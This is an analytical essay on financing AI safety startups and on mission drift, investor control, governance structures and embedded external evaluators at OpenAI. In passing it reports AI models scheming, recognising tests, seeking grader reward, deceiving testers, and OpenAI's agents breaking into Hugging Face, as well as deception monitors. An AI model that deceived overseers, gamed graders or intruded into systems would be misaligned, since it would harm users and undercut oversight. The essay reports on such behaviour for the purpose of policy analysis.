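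In one reply, Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum LessWrong, explains how a correct belief about AI could lead investors to fund harmful companies. He thinks nearly all startups are good for the world, except for a few that try to build very powerful AI or speed up AI research. But people who worry about AI often foresaw its progress before other investors did, and if they try to profit from that foresight, they have the biggest advantage when investing in those few harmful kinds of company.

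Another commenter listed interpretability, testing and security companies as positive, and put Anthropic among the debatable cases. A third said every general-purpose frontier AI company had been harmful on balance. The commenters also proposed changing founders' incentives, for instance by having a company sell an option to buy it for $1 billion, so that its founders would gain nothing from making it worth more than that.

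To address Thibodeau's concern, Coordinal planned to keep its software private and give access only to alignment researchers it had vetted. If 1,000 of them each paid $200 a month, annual revenue would be $2.4 million, and at 15 times revenue the company would be worth $36 million. SAIF's usual $100,000 investment could then have grown to $360,000 before dilution. But if only one such startup in five succeeded, the fund would get back 72 cents for each dollar it invested. Selling to every AI developer would have solved the revenue problem, but it would also have made the tools available for the work Coordinal was worried about.

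### What happened to clean energy

Investors have tried before to profit from work that mostly benefits outsiders. *Venture Capital and Cleantech* (Gaddy, Sivaram and O'Sullivan, 2016) found that venture firms put more than $25 billion into clean energy startups from 2006 to 2011 and lost over half of it. More than 90% of the companies funded after 2007 failed to return the money from their first large round.

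| What the company did | Returned for each dollar invested |
|---|---|
| Energy software | About $3.50 |
| Financing and installing proven technology | 25 cents |
| Other services, such as efficiency advice | 20 cents |
| New materials, chemicals or processes | 17 cents |
| New combinations of existing hardware | 5 cents |

These figures are approximate, because Gaddy and colleagues had to assume that the investors owned 12% of each company at exit. The figures also depend heavily on a few successful companies. Without Nest, a thermostat maker that Google bought for $3.2 billion, the annual return on companies funded in 2010 falls from 45% to −23%.

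"Venture Capital and Cleantech: The Wrong Model for Energy Innovation" gives four reasons why clean energy companies based on new science did so badly. The science took longer than investors would wait, factories cost hundreds of millions of dollars, the products had to compete with cheap fuel and cheap silicon panels, and big energy companies rarely bought startups. Investors responded by moving to energy software, much as AI safety founders move to middleware.

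*The Role of Venture Capital and Governments in Clean Energy* (van den Heuvel and Popp, 2022) attributes venture capital's poor record in clean energy mainly to weak demand. Among the almost 150,000 American startups in its data, digital energy companies did no better than other energy startups, although they need less capital. The paper also examines the January 2010 election in which a Republican unexpectedly won the late Ted Kennedy's Senate seat, which made a national climate law very unlikely. Venture investors then became less willing to fund clean energy, even though the technology had not changed.

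Weak demand explains why AI safety work goes unfunded better than the cost of factories. Alignment researchers need computing power but not factories, and large companies could acquire their startups, as OpenAI considered doing when it weighed paying $5 billion for Goodfire. But most alignment work lacks a customer who would be harmed by going without it. Clean energy has the same problem wherever polluters don't have to pay for the damage they cause.

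### Can alignment repeat solar power's success?

AE Studio, the consultancy that moved from brain interfaces to alignment, draws a more hopeful lesson from clean energy. Its 2025 essay *Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI* points out that solar panels cost $100 per watt in the 1970s and less than 30 cents now. People once dismissed clean power as a luxury, and now buy it because it is cheap. AE Studio expects alignment to follow the same path, because methods that make AI safer can also make it more useful. Its main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers developed it partly for safety, and the big laboratories adopted it because it made better products.

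This is less encouraging for venture investors than it sounds. The essay credits research, government policy and mass production for cheap solar power, and doesn't mention venture capital. Silicon panels became cheap while investors were losing money on alternatives such as Solyndra's. So solar power could succeed even though most of the startups that bet on new solar technology failed.

A deeper problem with the comparison is that nobody can measure how aligned a model is the way anyone can measure a solar panel's output, which let buyers see the price per watt fall. Customers notice when human feedback makes a chatbot more pleasant to use, but they wouldn't notice if it had also taught the model to hide its mistakes. Customers will therefore pay for the part of alignment that improves the product. The essay acknowledges that methods like human feedback are very unlikely to be enough for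 superintelligent systems, the ones that worry safety researchers most.

AE Studio later republished the argument as *Alignment can be the "Military-Grade Engineering" of AI* (Rosenblatt, 2025). The military comparison in the new title suggests that the comparison with clean energy was partly a way to reach a particular audience.

### What impact investors give up

Some limited partners will accept a lower return to do good. *Impact investing* (Barber, Morse and Yasuda, 2021) studied 4,659 funds that started between 1995 and 2014, of which 159 stated a social or environmental aim as well as a financial one. After allowing for differences such as industry, region and starting year, these impact funds earned 4.7 percentage points less a year. To test whether investors expected lower returns, the study also examined which funds they chose from those available. Their choices implied that they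 would knowingly give up 2.5 to 3.7 points a year.

At 12% a year, $10 million grows to about $31 million in ten years. At the lower rates these investors would accept, it grows to $22–25 million, so they are in effect donating $6–9 million. If the investors behind the $29 million of known risk-focused money were equally generous, they would give up about $18–26 million over ten years. That would be a useful subsidy for small companies, but Resolution's grant alone is at least six times as large.

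The comparison is loose, because only 6% of the impact funds focused on information technology, against 45% of the ordinary funds. The averages also overstate how far the typical impact fund lagged. The median impact fund returned 6.4% a year, only one percentage point less than the median ordinary fund. Huge winners from the 1990s internet boom raised the ordinary funds' average a lot.

The study also suggests a problem with how risk-focused funds present themselves. Investors gave up the most return for funds that helped the environment, poor people, or women and minorities. The study found no reliable sacrifice for funds in areas such as health and education. The samples were small, but Barber and colleagues think investors may sacrifice more when the benefit looks like a public good than when it looks like a business opportunity. Ralston tells people that safety can be very profitable.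 If they believe him, they have no reason to accept lower returns, and SAIF will find it harder to back an important company that will never earn much.

Foundations, development agencies and public pension funds were among the investors most willing to accept lower returns. Laws that require pension managers to put returns first made the investors they covered less willing to do so. Foundations would be a good first place for a safety fund to seek money for less profitable work.

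### Paying for what the market won't

Grants are the simplest way to fund safety work that venture capital doesn't. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) notes that funding rounds as large as this $160 million grant usually involve venture capital, but the funder, Coefficient Giving, will own none of Resolution. NeuronFeed's *Resolution secures $160M grant to accelerate AI alignment research* reports that $52 million of the grant depends on hiring targets and computing needs.

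Governments can fund the same kind of work. The Alignment Project, which Britain's AI Security Institute leads, gave more than £27 million to over 60 projects in its first round, an average of about £450,000. OpenAI contributed $7.5 million. But the institute says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, and researchers can't plan a ten-year project around funding that may not be repeated.

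The Alignment Project also tries to mix grants with equity. The UK government invited private funders to invest in alignment startups alongside donated cloud computing and its own grants of up to £1 million. Schmidt Sciences, one of the project's funders, names Halcyon Futures and the Safe AI Fund among the partners. A mixed fund could pay for a discovery with a grant, then invest in a company that turned it into a product, but it would have to decide who owned the discovery. If that company got exclusive rights, the public would have paid for a private monopoly, but investors might stay away if everyone could use the discovery.

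A purchase commitment assures developers of a buyer before they build a product. In 2009, five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to help buy pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. A safety funder could similarly promise $50 million for the first monitor to detect 90% of deliberate deceptions in a set of secret test models, on condition that everyone could then use it free. If a startup had a 10% chance of winning, the promise would be worth $5 million to it, and an investor could back the company without believing that deceptive AI is dangerous.

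The funder would have to define success before anyone had achieved it. That is possible for masks, for screening DNA orders or for proving that a particular program has no security holes. It is harder for detecting deception, because a monitor could pass the test by learning patterns specific to the test models. No one can yet write down what a satisfactory theory of alignment would have to prove, so grants suit alignment theory better.

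AE Studio proposes a weaker form of this idea: governments would give contracts, grants or computing credits to companies that adopt the best alignment methods. One reader asked whether officials could tell real safety work from capability research labeled as safety. This would be hard to judge, since the essay argues that the two often overlap.

The clean energy research supports creating demand before funding startups. Early public grants helped energy companies raise their first large private round, but van den Heuvel and Popp found that those companies were no more likely than others to succeed in the long run. If the same holds for AI safety, a grant to an auditing startup will do little unless a law or a large customer later requires audits.

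### Grant-makers have blind spots too

Mehta complains that nonprofits have effectively one big funder to convince, which overstates the problem somewhat. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announced funding for a safety research group from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others. But Coefficient Giving is named first, and a new group without FAR.AI's reputation may have fewer funders to ask.

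Mehta also thinks grant-makers favour research credentials and ideas that are already popular, while investors favour products. Work with none of these can go unfunded. Mehta spent $5,000 a month of personal savings while waiting up to six months for decisions, far longer than a company usually waits to hear from its customers.

Manifund says grant-makers miss good projects because each knows only certain people, places and subjects. It therefore gives budgets to individuals with specialist knowledge and lets them choose what to fund, a practice called regranting. In 2023, four of these regrantors gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, a research group that later merged into Resolution. Another paid $7,200 for five weeks of work by Rob Long, an expert on AI consciousness, who might otherwise have spent that time applying for jobs. Long later founded an organisation that has raised more than $2 million.

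Manifund calculates that if the Timaeus grant had been an investment, it would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than Manifund has ever spent on regranting. This comparison with venture capital measures how much money Timaeus and Resolution attracted, and doesn't yet show whether their research made AI safer. Manifund was also raising money when it published the figure, and it chose the example because it had gone well.

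Manifund now wants AI lab employees to fund part of its regranting, because many of its best regrantors have worked at labs and now have money to give. They know which research is promising and can fund it whether or not anyone will buy it. But an employee with $5 million in Anthropic shares may find it hard to fairly judge a watchdog that wants to investigate Anthropic.

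## Does a company's safety purpose survive its investors?

Investors who buy part of a safety company usually keep some say in what it does next and need it to grow, whereas a donor can fund a watchdog and then leave it alone. Critics think the pressure to grow usually turns a company that set out to reduce danger into one that does whatever sells, a change usually called mission drift.

### How common is drift?

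One critic, replying to a call for more AI safety startups, wrote that such companies have a very bad record of keeping to their purpose and almost always make things worse. A defender answered that Anthropic was the strongest example and that there were too few others to establish a pattern.

Neither side had counted how many investor-backed safety companies had drifted from their purpose. Relying on examples can overstate the drift. If investors had backed 50 safety companies and ten had drifted, critics could name ten bad examples, while most of the other 40 would be too small for anyone to mention. Examples can also understate it, because a startup that quietly swaps deception research for email filters may never appear on anyone's list of failures.

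Defenders add that research groups also drift from their purpose, as researchers chase prestigious publications, try to please grant-makers and expand their teams to gain influence. Defenders also argue that some drift is healthy, since a company whose original idea was wrong ought to change it. That is true, but sales are a poor guide to which ideas were wrong when the people a product protects aren't the ones paying for it.

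Defenders also say that one company's drift away from safety does little harm, because by some estimates the world already spends about $250 on making AI more capable for every dollar it spends on safety. This is true of most startups, but a company that becomes one of the largest AI developers can do much more harm than dozens of small ones.

Judd Rosenblatt, who runs the consultancy AE Studio and wants more alignment startups, agreed in an online discussion that founders might end up "optimizing for what will appeal to investors" instead of doing the most useful work. Another participant had warned that founders copy their investors' appetite for risk. A fund with 30 companies can welcome a plan that has a 5% chance of enormous success and otherwise ends in closure. The founders have only one company, and if it closes, its safety work probably stops.

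Rosenblatt hopes that investors who care about AI safety will think further ahead. He suggests that safety startups could share in one another's success through a trust. If 50 startups each gave the trust 1% of their shares and one became worth $10 billion, the trust would have $100 million, or $2 million for each startup. That might let some of them turn down profitable work that would distract them from safety, but the founders most likely to succeed would have the least reason to join.

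### How investors influence a company

Investors' most visible power comes from their seats on the board, which can replace the chief executive. A young company's board might have two founders and one investor. After two more funding rounds, it might have two founders, two investors and one outsider, who would break any tie between the two sides.

Venture investors also usually buy preferred shares, which come with vetoes over major decisions and a right to get their money back first when the company is sold. Suppose investors paid $20 million for 20% of a company and a buyer offers $25 million for all of it. The investors can take $20 million, which leaves $5 million for everyone else, so the founders would probably rather keep going. If the offer is $200 million, the investors do better by taking 20% of the price, or $40 million. The founders might still refuse because the buyer would stop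 selling the product to rival laboratories. But many contracts include a drag-along right, which lets a specified majority of shareholders force the rest to join a sale.

An investor may not need any of these rights to change what a company works on. A company with $6 million in cash that spends $500,000 a month will run out of money in a year. If its main investor says it will pay for another year of software for banks but not for deception research, the founders can look for other investors, but those investors will ask why the old one stopped.

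In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, a 2026 law-review article, Weiss uses the term "informal control" for the influence held by anyone who supplies something a company can't do without, such as money, computing power or expertise. Weiss argues that even directors who care only about the public may give in to such a supplier if the company would otherwise fail. The supplier could be a cloud provider that owns few shares, so keeping investors off the board would not solve the problem.

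### What the legal safeguards do

The most common safeguard is the public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. In Delaware, where most American startups register, the law lets only shareholders with a large enough stake sue a PBC's directors for neglecting its purpose. People harmed by the company's product can't use that law to make the directors weigh their interests.

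Weiss thinks the PBC form adds little. Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation can already spend money on safety if they can plausibly say it will help shareholders in the long run, and courts rarely second-guess them. Shareholders in venture-backed startups also seldom sue, because investors with a reputation for suing founders would lose future deals. So the PBC form protects directors who want to put safety first from a fairly small risk of being sued, and does little to make other directors do the same.

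A stronger safeguard gives power to people who don't profit from the company. Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, created the Long-Term Benefit Trust for this purpose. As Anthropic described it in 2023, trustees with no financial stake would choose some of the company's directors and eventually most of them, although a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Weiss worries mainly that outsiders, even if their motives are better than the founders', may know much less about the technology and could miss a danger that an engineer would notice.

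OpenAI tried to limit investors' financial incentives as well as their power. In 2019 it introduced a cap on their returns. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, or $1 billion on $10 million, and anything above the cap was to go to the nonprofit that controlled the company.

Weiss argues that a cap on returns can make investors less willing to wait for safety. Suppose an investor's capped stake would pay the full $1 billion if the company released a model today. After another year of testing, the stake would be equally likely to be worth $3 billion or $500 million before the cap. An uncapped investor would expect $1.75 billion from waiting and would support it, but the capped investor would expect only $750 million and would want to release now. The cap also does what it was meant to do, which is remove the reward for a reckless gamble on extreme profits,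 so its overall effect depends on whether the company is tempted to gamble or to release early.

Caps on returns also don't constrain investors who want something other than a return on their shares. A large technology company may invest in a laboratory to get early access to its models or to sell it computing power, and can earn far more that way than the cap allows it to earn on its shares.

These arrangements fit awkwardly with ordinary startup financing, in which founders and investors share control and everyone hopes for unlimited gains. Weiss fears that unusual structures will put off the investors and talented staff that responsible companies need. That seems a bigger problem for profit caps than for PBCs, since Anthropic raised billions as a PBC.

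### OpenAI's safeguards under pressure

OpenAI's arrangement lasted about six and a half years. In late 2024 the company announced plans to replace it, and a group of AI researchers and legal experts asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*, the group thought the public would lose a nonprofit mission that came before profit, state officials' power to enforce the board's duty to that mission, and the nonprofit's right to returns above the cap.

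The officials won some concessions before OpenAI became a PBC in October 2025. The nonprofit kept control, and its mission still takes precedence over profit in decisions about safety and security. Not For Private Gain, the campaign behind the letter, welcomed this but regretted that the rule doesn't clearly cover conflicts in other areas, such as lobbying. OpenAI could therefore have to put safety first when it releases a model but still be free to oppose a law that would require its rivals to do the same.

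The nonprofit's control also depends on who sits on its board. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the deal, nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The agreement required one more director who served only the nonprofit, and OpenAI appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano about six weeks before the deadline. The two directors who serve only the nonprofit can ask difficult questions, but they can't win a vote without support from directors who also have duties to the company's investors.

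OpenAI is a warning because it began with stronger safeguards than almost any startup could negotiate. State officials were able to preserve some of them because a charity was involved. A safety startup that begins as an ordinary company would have no attorney general to defend its mission.

### Did Anthropic drift?

Anthropic's critics say it started as a safety company and now speeds up the technology it warned about. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a recent report on how much Anthropic uses AI to accelerate its own development has alarmed people in the field. They fear that AI will soon build more powerful successors with little human involvement.

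The favourable reading is that a company has to be at the frontier to influence it. Anthropic has used its position to argue for limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. It also promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI, which Mowshowitz describes as a response to Anthropic's. A small research group could have proposed the same thing, but OpenAI would have had much less reason to match it.

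Anthropic has also put off its next frontier pretraining run until at least January 2027 and will wait 14 days before using newly trained frontier models for research, according to a summary that accompanies EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. These delays are better evidence of a safety purpose than a mission statement because Anthropic could lose its lead, though a short delay threatens that lead much less if a rival also slows down.

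The two sides disagree partly about what would count as Anthropic drifting from its purpose. Its growth was part of the plan if the purpose was to make frontier AI safer by building it carefully, but growth is the problem, however careful the company is, if the purpose was to avoid hastening dangerous AI. The company's conduct can't settle this part of the dispute, because the two sides disagree about which promise mattered.

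It is also unclear whether investors caused the change, if there was one. No venture firm owned more than 5% of Anthropic when it listed in November 2026, so none could have dictated its strategy alone. Competition with OpenAI and Google would have pushed Anthropic to build larger models even without pressure from investors.

Now that Anthropic is listed, it can raise money without persuading any particular fund, but all its shareholders can see what a decision costs them. With the company valued at $1.6 trillion, a delay that lowered the share price by 5% would cost shareholders $80 billion. Many of the employees who would have to recommend the delay own shares. The Trust would be tested most if the trustees wanted a pause that both shareholders and staff opposed.

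### Apollo Research before and after venture money

Apollo Research is a better case for studying investors' influence, because it did similar work before and after it took their money. It began in 2023 with eight researchers and engineers and planned to audit leading AI laboratories. A charity handled its finances, and Apollo reported a funding gap of $1.4 million for its first year. By May 2024, according to Apollo Research (2024), it was testing AI models for deception, studying their internal workings and advising on policy.

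Apollo Research became a public benefit corporation in January 2026, which it called the best way to pursue its mission of reducing extreme risks. It had raised a seed round to build products (Apollo Research, 2026). The venture firm 50Y led the round, and Juniper, SAIF and several others joined. More investors wanted to take part than Apollo had room for. Donations still pay for some of its research and governance.

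Luthien, another nonprofit that became a PBC, converted for more practical reasons. It had joined Seldon's accelerator, which accepts only for-profit companies, and complained that grants came too slowly to keep up with its market. When accelerators and investors require a for-profit company, founders may change their organization's legal form before any customer has asked for a product.

Apollo reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors" who are independent of the company. This gives them one vote on a board of three, still only one on a board of five, and two on a board of six. They can slow a decision and make the other directors justify it, but they need other directors' votes to stop it. Apollo lists Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, as a director, so at least one member of the board has written at length about AI catastrophe.

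Apollo now offers a product called Watcher, and in 2026 it was hiring both for monitoring and for research on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Monitoring is close to the security middleware that Mehta said investors preferred. It also follows from Apollo's mission, since a company that studies how agents deceive people should be good at catching agents that do.

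Apollo has kept publishing so far. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists 16 assessments of new models since August 2024. Ten came in the 17 months before Apollo changed form and six in the six months after, though none is dated later than July 2026. Some of the later findings were unwelcome to laboratories. Apollo found that Meta's Muse Spark showed more signs of recognizing that it was being tested than any other model Apollo had studied. It declined to formally assess Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In July it published evidence that the training that laboratories use for their products makes models more inclined to seek whatever they think a grader will reward.

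This is encouraging, but Apollo's investors have held their shares for less than a year, and pressure to sell usually comes much later. The list also shows that Apollo's dependence on OpenAI began before the investors arrived, with 12 of the 16 assessments covering OpenAI's models. Without OpenAI's cooperation, Apollo would lose most of this work, whether it was a charity or a company.

### Who assesses OpenAI, and who decides what they publish?

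After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, outside evaluators argued that testing finished models was not enough. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such testing couldn't have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. In September, Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". In November, OpenAI named four groups that would send staff to work inside the company.

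| Assessor | Form | What it will examine | An important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | PBC with venture investors | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Can't freely publish what employees say |
| Goodfire | Venture-backed company, partly owned by Anthropic | Models' internal workings during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
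| METR | Nonprofit | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one training run at first |
| Transluce | Nonprofit | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Can't publish results on internal-only models |

Goodfire has the most obvious conflicts of interest. Anthropic owns part of it and could benefit from bad news about OpenAI, its rival. But OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion a few months earlier and might do so again, so Goodfire's other shareholders have a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. These opposing interests don't necessarily cancel out. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. It may still be very useful, since OpenAI's researchers can act on what they learn, but the public shouldn't treat it as an audit.

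Apollo's conflict is milder. It sells monitoring and does research with OpenAI, so it could lose future work over a harsh report. But its reputation for independence is also part of what it sells, and a report that missed a serious problem could ruin that reputation.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and desks. OpenAI approves each team member after checking for security risks and conflicts of interest. It sees the report before publication and can ask Transluce to remove trade secrets and other non-public information. Transluce can tell readers if these limits seriously affected its conclusions.

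Transluce's six-week pilot includes at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. If that model deceived its testers and the released models didn't, Transluce couldn't publish the result. It would give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI nonprofit's board. The committee, which also hears disputes over redactions, may be more independent than the board as a whole, but it is still part of OpenAI.

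Apollo's six staff have four months. The terms that Mowshowitz quotes let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not to redact a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer said that a monitor had been off for a week and OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo would need to find the gap in the records. Otherwise it could report only that OpenAI had refused to confirm something, and how the refusal limited its conclusions.

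OpenAI also has rules on conflict disclosures, cooling-off periods and time to respond before publication. A cooling-off period usually makes people wait before they move between an assessor and the company it assessed, which discourages researchers from going easy on a future employer. But because it covers only individual job moves, it would not stop a laboratory from buying the assessor outright.

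*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI set out in September include a delay before publication, which gives the company time to fix what the assessors find. The delay makes sense for a security hole that criminals could exploit, but less sense for evidence that a model deceives its users, who could protect themselves sooner if they knew.

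These terms are still better than OpenAI's earlier ones, because assessors can now at least describe the limits on their work. The earlier contracts, excerpted in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), required testers to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything and made the agreement itself confidential. OpenAI offered to pay all its assessors, but never made payment depend on the results.

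Critics wanted the assessors to have much more access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

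By early December, Apollo was criticising OpenAI in public. EconoTimes reported that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo had already said that the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, and researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding. This is some evidence that venture funding hasn't silenced Apollo, because OpenAI is the laboratory it works with most.

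The restrictions also apply to the nonprofits. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that participating AI companies approved which of their non-public information METR could disclose. So a company's control over access limits what the public learns at least as much as an assessor's investors do. Replacing every venture-backed assessor with a nonprofit would remove some conflicts of interest but leave that control in place. A law that guaranteed assessors access and let them publish would do more.

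### A record that could measure drift

To find out how often companies drift from their safety purpose, researchers would need to follow every safety company that investors backed from 2023 to 2027, including those that closed. They should follow each one for at least ten years, the usual life of a venture fund. The full results wouldn't be available until 2037, but a first report in 2032 could cover the first five years after each company was funded.

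Each company would write down its safety purpose when it first took investors' money. Every year it would report how much staff time went to that purpose, which safety projects it dropped and why, and who controlled its board. Researchers would also record whether it had published findings that embarrassed a customer. People who didn't know how each organisation was funded could then judge whether a change was drift or a sensible correction. Dropping a detector because it failed its tests would be a correction, while dropping one that worked because banks wanted email filters would be drift.

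The same study should follow research groups that rely on grants, because defenders say those groups drift too. If 40% of the companies drifted and 20% of the research groups did, researchers would need about 80 of each to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Juniper, SAIF and Halcyon together have only 22 publicly named companies. If six of those drifted, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 50%, which is too wide a range to show which side is right.
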